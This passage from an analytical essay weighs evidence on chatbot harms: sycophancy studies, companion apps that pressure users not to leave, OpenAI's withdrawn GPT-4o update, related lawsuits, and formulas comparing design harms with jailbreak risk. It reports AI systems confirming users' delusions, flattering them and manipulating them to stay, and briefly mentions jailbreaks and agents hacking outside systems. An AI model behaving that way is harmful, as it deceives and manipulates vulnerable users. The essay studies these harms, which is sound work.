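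Claude models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude typically confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy or that they were a prophet. It rarely invented the belief. Users usually arrived with a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on the answer.

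Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300. The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A company that reports one average for its whole product can therefore lower that rate just by attracting more programmers.

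A reply with the potential to cause harm may not cause any. Confirming a delusion, for example, may have no effect on a user who was joking or who already believed it completely. Sharma and colleagues therefore also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual distortion of actions in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, since most people who regret a message probably don't return to the chatbot to say so.

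That is probably right for regret, but the reality figure could also be too high as a measure of the harm Claude caused. Someone who ends a relationship after Claude confirms a conspiracy theory might have ended it anyway, and a transcript can't show whether they would have. The ratings were also loose. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a model that called every moderate case severe would pass that check too.

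Anthropic's rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users. If every conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion, someone who had 20 conversations a week would have a 1.5% chance of at least one case that week. The true share of users affected is probably much lower, because a few people likely account for many of the cases.

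Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more thumbs-up ratings than average. The same was true when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how those who did would have rated a more careful reply. Still, a company that judges its product by user satisfaction will probably miss this kind of harm and may count it as a success.

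Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data can't show why. The models may have got worse, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so that complaints about those fell and personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback.

### Following people over time

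Researchers who survey the same people twice can at least see who changed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that people who used AI companions more had lower well-being at a follow-up survey, after accounting for their well-being at the start, and links this to less contact with other people.

In the main analysis, though, the researchers measured use and well-being at the same follow-up. Someone who lost their job between the surveys might have become unhappy and then started talking to a companion more, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating people's chatbot use between the surveys, and the link between use and well-being stayed negative. But they built the simulated figures from the two real measurements, which can't show whether the unhappiness or the heavier use came first.

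### Experiments on flattery

Lonely people may choose to use a product more, which makes it hard to tell whether the product harms them. Random assignment solves this problem because participants don't choose their own level of use. In the experiment on real quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked to a flattering chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the team's two earlier experiments, in which about 800 people each imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. Flattery reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21% in those experiments, compared with 10% for real quarrels. This difference is consistent with people holding firmer views about their own lives than about a stranger's.

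The team also looked at what people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had read an unflattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. A written apology is closer to behaviour than a rating on a seven-point scale, though it is not the same as apologising to a friend in person.

The comparison group is the main weakness. The other chatbot disapproved of what the participants had done, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. This hardly matters to a company choosing between the two chatbots, but it matters for a claim that flattery leaves people worse off than if they had asked nobody.

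A later experiment separated the two effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group.

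The gap in satisfaction divided by the spread of individual scores, a measure called Cohen's *d*, was 0.20. A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. This difference is small for one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasted. The team had listed satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure, so somebody should repeat the result before relying on it.

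Several feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, flattered participants spent about as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral one did. This result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but it makes it more likely that part of the effect they found came from the disapproving chatbot. Two members of Cheng's team also worked on the later study, so no independent group has tested either finding.

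### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Engagement-driven design is easier to isolate when it consists of a single message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o held 200 short conversations with each app and ended each one with a farewell. Five of the apps replied with emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Typical replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for well-being, never did this, so the pressure is evidently not an unavoidable result of using a language model.

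To find out whether the pressure works, the team had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those whose companion hinted that it had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The relative increase is large because hardly anyone in the polite group replied, but the hint kept people in the app for only 82 more seconds.

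This is strong evidence that one design feature changes behaviour, but staying for a minute and a half is not in itself an injury. The best sign that something was wrong is that participants weren't staying because they enjoyed the conversation. In the 250 continued conversations that the team read, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many seemed to be answering out of politeness. The feature's reach is also limited, because only 12 to 23% of conversations in the three sets the team examined contained a goodbye, although the share was higher in long conversations. Nobody has yet shown whether months of such goodbyes make people lonelier or just annoy them enough to delete the app, though participants in a further experiment said they were more inclined to stop using a companion that behaved this way.

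### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these experiments, which lasted four weeks. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

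The differences over the four weeks were small, and the warmer, more human chatbot did not do more harm. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the regression coefficients for the two voices compared with text were −0.04 and −0.03, meaning slightly less loneliness. People who used the engaging voice were also slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic.

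But the team compared people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, and the design affected how much time people spent. People given the engaging voice spent about 6.2 minutes a day, while those given text spent 4.4. If a feature does harm only by keeping people talking, an analysis that holds time constant will remove that harm and make the feature look safe. To judge an engagement-driven feature, researchers also need to compare everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, without adjusting for time spent.

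In a randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned people a voice and a topic, but participants decided how long to talk. As in a survey, the finding therefore can't show that longer use caused these outcomes, and the researchers themselves call it a correlation.

Average use was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, the kind of use that plaintiffs allege in several of the lawsuits against OpenAI.

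### Evidence of benefit

A measurement that can detect only harm will miss the ways chatbots also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion eases loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In the four-week trial, loneliness fell slightly in all the groups. But every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the drop or people just felt less lonely at that time of year. Participants also spent slightly less time with other people by the end.

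Participants in the three-week study felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the others, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this feeling brought none of the benefits outside the conversations that usually follow when another person understands us. A chatbot can make someone feel better in the evening and still leave their social life slightly worse after three weeks, so a study that measured only one of these effects would be misleading.

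Less warmth isn't automatically safer either. In the four-week trial, the neutral voice more often failed to offer support than the engaging one did, and its heaviest users reported more compulsive use than heavy users of text. Removing a feature can also hurt people who rely on it. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief. Their reaction doesn't prove the feature had been good for them, but a company that measured well-being only in the week after the removal might have concluded that it had.

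### A trial that removes one feature

To tie a harm to a design feature, researchers would randomly give some people a version of the product with the feature and others a version without it, and then see how their lives went. No published study has done this with a live product for months. For flattery, it could work as follows:

1. **Define both versions.** "Without flattery" could mean neutral or disapproving, and the two may have different effects. Three groups would be better than two.
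2. **Check that the versions differ as intended.** *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire for this. People who tried a chatbot designed to flatter and one designed not to rated them very differently, with a *d* of 2.32. They also found the flattering one somewhat more excited (*d* of 0.46), so a trial with those two chatbots would test excitement as well as agreement.
3. **Assign people, not conversations.** Each person should keep the same version for the whole trial, with the product's memory switched on. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chat history after every conversation, which made for a clean experiment but an unrealistic product.
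4. **Choose one main outcome beforehand.** With 20 outcomes and no real effect, researchers have about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result if the outcomes are independent. The plan should name a benefit to measure too.
5. **Measure it outside the chat.** People may confide less in a chatbot that flatters them less. If the researchers counted suicidal messages, the colder version could appear to have prevented distress when it had only stopped people from mentioning it.
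6. **Follow everyone for months, including people who quit.** Those who leave may be the ones who recovered, or the ones the product upset most.
7. **Allow long conversations.** OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so a trial that ends every session after 15 minutes would miss the conditions it most needs to test.

Both groups would need the same crisis protections, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial early. Adding a feature that researchers suspect of harm would be hard to justify. Removing it from a random half of the people who already have it is much easier to defend, provided that the researchers watch for distress caused by the removal. They should analyse new users separately, since people who never had the feature can't miss it.

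A company could measure much of the harm from ordinary use with little extra work whenever it repairs a product. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for all users at nearly the same time, so it had no comparison group. When a problem isn't urgent, a company could send the repair to a random half of its users two months before the rest.

### Why rare harms need enormous trials

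The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. Suppose that a share *p* of users suffer the harm with the feature in place, and that removing the feature prevents a fraction *r* of those cases. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

7.85 × (2 − *r*) / (*p* × *r*²)

people, as long as the harm is rare. The table below assumes that removing the feature prevents a fifth of cases, except in the first row, which uses the standard formula for average scores.

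| Outcome | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A difference in average satisfaction of *d* = 0.20 | 390 |
| A harm that affects 1% of users during the trial | 35,000 |
| A harm as common as OpenAI's weekly figure for suicidal planning (0.15%) | 235,000 |
| A harm that affects one user in 10,000, about as rare as suicide over a year in many countries | 3.5 million |

If the feature caused a tenth of the cases instead of a fifth, each of the last three figures would be about four times as large. False alarms also increase the trial size needed. If half the people a detector flags are not suicidal, a 20% fall in true cases appears as only a 10% fall in flagged cases, and the trial again has to be about four times as large.

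University researchers can't recruit 470,000 people for a trial, but that is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Only the developers can run trials this large, and they would be testing their own products, so an outside team would at least need to register the plan and hold a copy of the data.

Researchers with less money can study people who are more likely to be affected. Suppose flattery lowers well-being by one standard deviation in 1% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then a *d* of 0.01, and a trial on ordinary users would need about 157,000 people per group. If the researchers could recruit from a population in which 20% were susceptible, such as people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, they would need about 390 per group. This smaller trial would not measure the effect on the average user, but the main concern is the minority who are seriously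 harmed.

Researchers can also save effort by measuring something common that is expected to lead to the rare harm, such as isolation instead of suicide. But improving the common measure may not reduce the rare harm. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict death, and a 1989 trial found that the drugs increased deaths. A version of ChatGPT that reduced isolation might well prevent some suicides too, but researchers would have to test whether it did.

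Small trials can also give false reassurance. Suppose a company removes a feature for 10,000 users, keeps it for another 10,000, and looks for a harm that affects 0.15% of people. If the feature causes a fifth of the cases, the company should expect about 15 cases among users with the feature and 12 among those without it. It could truthfully announce that a randomized trial of 20,000 people had found no significant difference, although the trial had almost no chance of finding one. The company should report the range of effects that its data can't rule out, which here would include the feature doubling the rate of harm or cutting it by a third.

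## How to trace harm to company targets, schedules and budgets

A trial could prove that a flattering chatbot harms people without explaining why a company released one. For that, an investigator has to find out what the company rewarded, what it checked before release, and who could have stopped the release. Nobody needs to have wanted the harm, because three ordinary decisions can produce it:

1. The company trains the model to write replies that users approve of.
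2. Staff build several versions, try them on small groups of users, and favour the one people like best or return to most.
3. Someone warns that the winning version behaves oddly, and managers trust the numbers over the warning.

Developers usually train a chatbot on several reward signals at once. Each signal scores a reply, and the developer decides how much each score counts. In a made-up example, a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a share *w* of the total, training favours flattery when

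0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which is true when *w* is above one third. At 30%, the candid reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who moved the weight from 30% to 40% might think of it as a small adjustment, and would never have told the model to flatter anyone.

Choosing between versions of a product can make it more flattering even when training doesn't reward flattery. If the versions happen to differ in how flattering they are, and people return more often to the flattering ones, a company that picks the version with the highest return rate will tend to pick a more flattering one.

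### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

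OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. The update's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and they describe how the company chose between versions of the update. Engineers had built many versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. On this evidence, approval influenced the training,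 while the choice of version also depended partly on return visits. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the model directly to bring people back, which would be a more serious charge.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. If the dates on the channel's messages confirm that timing, managers overruled a much clearer warning than OpenAI described.

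Users complained almost immediately. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI called that version "more balanced". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was GG, a version from late March, and Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include GG. The company didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

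These dates matter in court. Adam Raine died two weeks before HH's release, so HH can't have contributed to his death, although GG might have.

### Telling an incentive from a mistake

Companies make mistakes even without commercial pressure, so a bad release alone does not show that an incentive caused it. Five kinds of evidence help show whether one did.

| Evidence | Suggests a mistake | Suggests an incentive |
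|---|---|---|
| Launch criteria | Staff checked for the harm, and the check missed it | Popularity could decide a launch, and no check for the harm could block one |
| Internal warnings | Nobody noticed, or managers acted once somebody did | Managers heard a specific warning and went ahead for commercial reasons |
| Staffing | A team was watching for the harm but lacked a tool | The company hired for growth and had nobody watching |
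| Testing time | Staff had enough time and ran the wrong test | A launch date cut the right test short |
| Recurrence | The repair lasts | The failure returns when the repair costs users |

The launch criteria are the clearest evidence about GPT-4o, because OpenAI described them itself. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide, but it used its measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A model that agreed with everybody could therefore pass the review. OpenAI has since promised to let problems of personality and behaviour block a launch too, even when user trials look good.

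Warnings about emotional dependence had begun years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that its technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when asked about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Some of her colleagues objected because they thought adults should be free to use companion apps as they liked, so the objections weren't all commercial. OpenAI and Replika, the companion app at issue, eventually stopped working together, so OpenAI didn't ignore every such warning.

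In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. User reports also didn't always reach someone who could act on them. *Chatbot Psychosis*, a December 2025 blog post, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, on Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler says Brooks told OpenAI's support staff that he was reporting psychological harm, and they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. One bad reply doesn't establish that support was understaffed, so an investigator would want to know how many people answered such reports and how that number changed as ChatGPT grew.

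The evidence about testing time mostly concerns GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, which several sets of plaintiffs say followed a single week of safety testing. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also quotes an employee's remark that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. It cites a public warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o out instead of acting on it. But Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety research, posted that warning on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch. His post is evidence of OpenAI's culture at the time of the launch, but not that managers ignored a warning beforehand.

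The record on recurrence is mixed. GG remained ChatGPT's default after the April withdrawal until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less flattering model. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four people with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. If the friendlier settings scored much worse on OpenAI's new sycophancy tests and the company kept them anyway, the case that an incentive was responsible would be far stronger.

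The company may also have demanded less evidence for a popular change than for an unpopular one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers who had worked on the four-week study of ChatGPT users suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. Their doubts were reasonable, since the study couldn't show that long use caused harm. But the company didn't require proof of long-term benefit to release HH, only good test scores and a trial in which users liked it.

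The evidence suggests that OpenAI's incentives made a mistake like the April update likely. When the user trial and the testers disagreed, OpenAI followed the trial, which was the measure tied to growth. There is no sign that anyone intended to build a model that flatters users.

### Whether to call the police

Investigators can use the same evidence for harms unrelated to flattery. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), she then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the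 attack. Evading a ban defeats a safeguard but isn't a jailbreak, because it doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded.

About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. The Standard, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that some urged leaders to do so and that leaders decided against it. In lawsuits filed in September, survivors allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. They make part of this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says the investigators report to him. He calls it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, was involved in the decision, and denies that public relations influenced it. British Columbia has also sued.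 Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province blames Altman and other leaders, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

The dispute is about the threshold for a referral to the police and who applied it. OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. According to Seek Your Sounds, the company said it avoids over-enforcement because a police visit can be distressing. A desire for engagement explains little here, since OpenAI had already banned the account. The company also had a detector and a team to review what it found.

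That is a real cost, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on its size. Suppose a needless police visit does harm *C*, and a referral that stops an attack prevents harm *B*. If *p* is the chance that a referral would stop an attack, it is worth making when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is a probability of about one in 1,000, far below what most people would call imminent. A threshold that low could also mean nearly 1,000 needless visits for every attack prevented, which many people would object to. To judge OpenAI's decision, an investigator would need to know how many other flagged accounts looked equally alarming but were not followed by an attack.

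The investigator would also need the reasons people gave at the time. If staff worried about privacy and false alarms, the decision may have been a defensible judgement that had a terrible outcome. If they worried about bad publicity, the plaintiffs are right about the incentive. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI's vice-president Ann O'Leary has since said the company would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. OpenAI was therefore able to lower its threshold for referral, but her statement doesn't explain why the threshold had been so high.

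### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints therefore don't count as eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

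The states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived people by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people plan suicide or violence. They describe sycophancy and the imitation of human feeling as ways to increase engagement and build dependence. They say the company did too little safety testing between releases and broke a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. They also complain that some safeguards are easy to bypass, so the same lawsuits cover both jailbreaks and structural failures. Other claims concern children's data and AI agents that hacked outside systems.

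Florida had sued on 1 June, naming Altman as a defendant too. Shanley, in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to raise engagement and subscription revenue. The state also alleges that the company suppressed internal warnings. The state's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. PPC Land, a marketing news site, goes further and calls sycophancy a "designed feature". The admission is good evidence that OpenAI's training choices produced the flattery, but not that anyone intended it.

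OpenAI told Florida that it had "industry-leading protections and policies", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. In reply to the eight states, it pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri called for industry-wide rules. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the incidents may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The campaign group Common Sense Media says some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

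The company also says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but a few could still be using it heavily. If 1% spent five hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average.

The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. A New Mexico jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under a similar law (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Internal warnings would be powerful evidence because they would show what the company knew when it made its claims. But a state could win by proving that OpenAI misled people, without proving that an engagement target caused anyone's death.

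A separate investigation by 42 states may produce better evidence about targets. The states have subpoenaed documents on user engagement, retention and internal policies, according to The Next Web (2026). *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena also covers sycophancy.

### Liability for design

The families suing over ChatGPT have to show that its design caused an injury. Their best precedent is the California verdict against Meta and YouTube for negligently designing addictive platforms. The judge let that verdict stand on 9 June 2026.

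The companies had argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the First Amendment protected them. Section 230 generally shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. According to Mondaq's commentary on the order, the judge answered the Section 230 argument by citing the evidence of harm from Instagram's design alone, and by noting that the judge had repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on protected activity. For the First Amendment argument, the companies relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects platforms' choices about which posts to carry, but the judge held that this decision did not address harm from design features.

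The order doesn't bind other courts, and Meta says it expects an appeal court to reverse it.

Section 230 will probably help chatbot makers less, because the company's own model writes the replies. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) says courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots, while Mondaq says only that it hasn't been central to individual injury suits. The First Amendment may matter more, because courts haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech, and a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words.

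The GPT-4o update offers plaintiffs one way to separate a company's decisions from its model's replies. OpenAI chose the reward signals and launch criteria before any user tried the new version. A plaintiff could challenge the decision to train on thumbs-up ratings without asking a court to punish OpenAI for any particular sentence. They would still have to show that this decision changed the replies they received.

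Mondaq expects plaintiffs to rely more on failure to warn, the claim that a company knew of a risk such as emotional dependence and didn't tell users. This claim would partly avoid the problem of separating design from content.

### What companies study and leave out

A company's incentives may also affect which harms its researchers look for. Strauss and colleagues reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from the companies. They then searched all 9,439 papers for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 67 papers on these subjects from the companies (4% of corporate output) and 217 from the universities (6%).

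Only six corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with what the team calls behavioural risks, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Just four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering, so there is little research on safeguards as well as on flattery.

These counts are better evidence that the subject is neglected than that profit is the reason. The behavioural papers make up about 0.4% of output at both the companies and the universities, and universities don't have engagement targets. Academics may avoid the subject because they can't get the data, which companies control and have legal reasons to withhold. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought that puts unlikely catastrophes first, a view researchers can hold sincerely whatever its effect on their employer's revenue.

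The search method has limits too. The team found behavioural papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", so they would have missed a paper on loneliness that used none of them. They also counted papers on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training goals, and these may not concern users at all. The data end in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update drew public criticism for sycophancy.

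### Budgets for safeguards

Differences in jailbreak resistance may also reveal company priorities. In FAR.AI's comparison of four models, the two cheapest to jailbreak came from xAI and Google, both well-funded companies. The gap between those two and the best defended models therefore probably reflects how much effort each company chose to put into defending its models.

It could also reflect different views about refusals. A company that strongly dislikes turning away legitimate users may deliberately accept weaker protection, even with a large safety team. Four models are too few to rule this out, and nobody outside the companies knows what each one spent. Tracking one company over time would provide better evidence. If xAI disclosed how many people and how much computing power it took to make Grok more resistant to biology jailbreaks, outsiders could begin to estimate the staff and computing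 power needed to close the remaining gaps.

### The case against blaming incentives

People return to useful products as well as addictive ones. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company watches return visits because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." OpenAI could test this explanation by breaking down HH's higher return rate by what people were doing. The explanation would look right if the extra visits were mostly for coding and homework, and wrong if they were mostly for long personal conversations, especially if the same people later said they wished they had used ChatGPT less.

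Complaints are also a selective record. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, out of about 800 million weekly users, and nobody knows how many would have had a crisis anyway. NPR counted more than 40 lawsuits over harm to chatbot users before September's filings, and most involved ChatGPT. But the states themselves say that ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, so it would attract many of the suits even if it were no worse than its rivals. Employees who talk to reporters may be the ones who lost the argument inside the company, so I would be cautious about the Slack channel and the Code Orange. I would be much less cautious about the release of HH over testers' doubts, because OpenAI has admitted it.

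Finally, companies under similar commercial pressure behave differently, so that pressure evidently doesn't dictate what they release. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested varied widely in how often they pressed users to stay. OpenAI also released a less flattering model in August 2025, while competition was getting fiercer.

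Having a test doesn't solve the problem either, since Claude still sometimes confirmed users' delusions in late 2025. Anthropic's incentives may have differed somewhat from OpenAI's, because so many of its users come for help with software. It would be fairer to compare companies that sell the same kind of product to the same kind of customer but have different rules about who can stop a launch.

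## How to combine the measurements into an order of priority

To decide whether to repair a harmful design before strengthening jailbreak defences, a safety team has to express both kinds of harm in one unit, such as deaths a year, and then estimate how much harm each job would prevent. The team can't decide this just by knowing why the company released the design.

### Two formulas

The harm from ordinary use is roughly

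people exposed × rate of bad replies × chance that a bad reply causes a loss that would not otherwise occur × size of the loss

or, in symbols, *E* × *b* × *c* × *L*. The harm from jailbreaks is roughly

serious attackers × share who get through × uplift × size of the loss

or *A* × *s* × *u* × *M*. Uplift here means the amount by which a successful jailbreak raises the chance that the attacker causes the loss.

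The but-for test is built into *c* and *u*, so neither formula counts a loss that would have happened anyway.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula similar to the jailbreak formula. It multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats safeguards as a delay, whereas the formula above assumes that an attacker either gets past them or doesn't. The attacker in that paper is a novice with less than $30,000, and only a project of more than two weeks counts as an attempt. A one-off delay of seven hours would barely slow such a person, but many would give up if they faced another seven-hour delay every few questions. So *s* depends on the attackers' patience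 as well as on the safeguards, and a team that measures it with bored contractors will underestimate it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and asked nine security experts for estimates on one of them. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and that advice applies much more strongly to the example below.

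### A worked example

The inputs in this example are made up, except for OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them show possible suicidal planning in any given week. That makes 7.8 million user-weeks a year (a person in trouble for three weeks counts three times). If the chatbot gives one bad reply in 5% of those user-weeks, it gives 390,000 a year. If one in 100,000 of those replies causes a death, the product causes 3.9 deaths a year.

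Suppose also that 200 serious attackers a year try to jailbreak the same product and 10% succeed. Each of those 20 successes raises the probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people by *u*, so the expected toll is 20,000*u* deaths. The two harms are equal when *u* is about 1 in 5,100.

The weakest input is the one in 100,000, so it makes sense to vary it tenfold each way.

| Chance that a bad reply causes a death | Deaths a year from bad replies | Uplift at which jailbreaks kill as many |
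|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | 1 in 510 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.9 | 1 in 5,100 |
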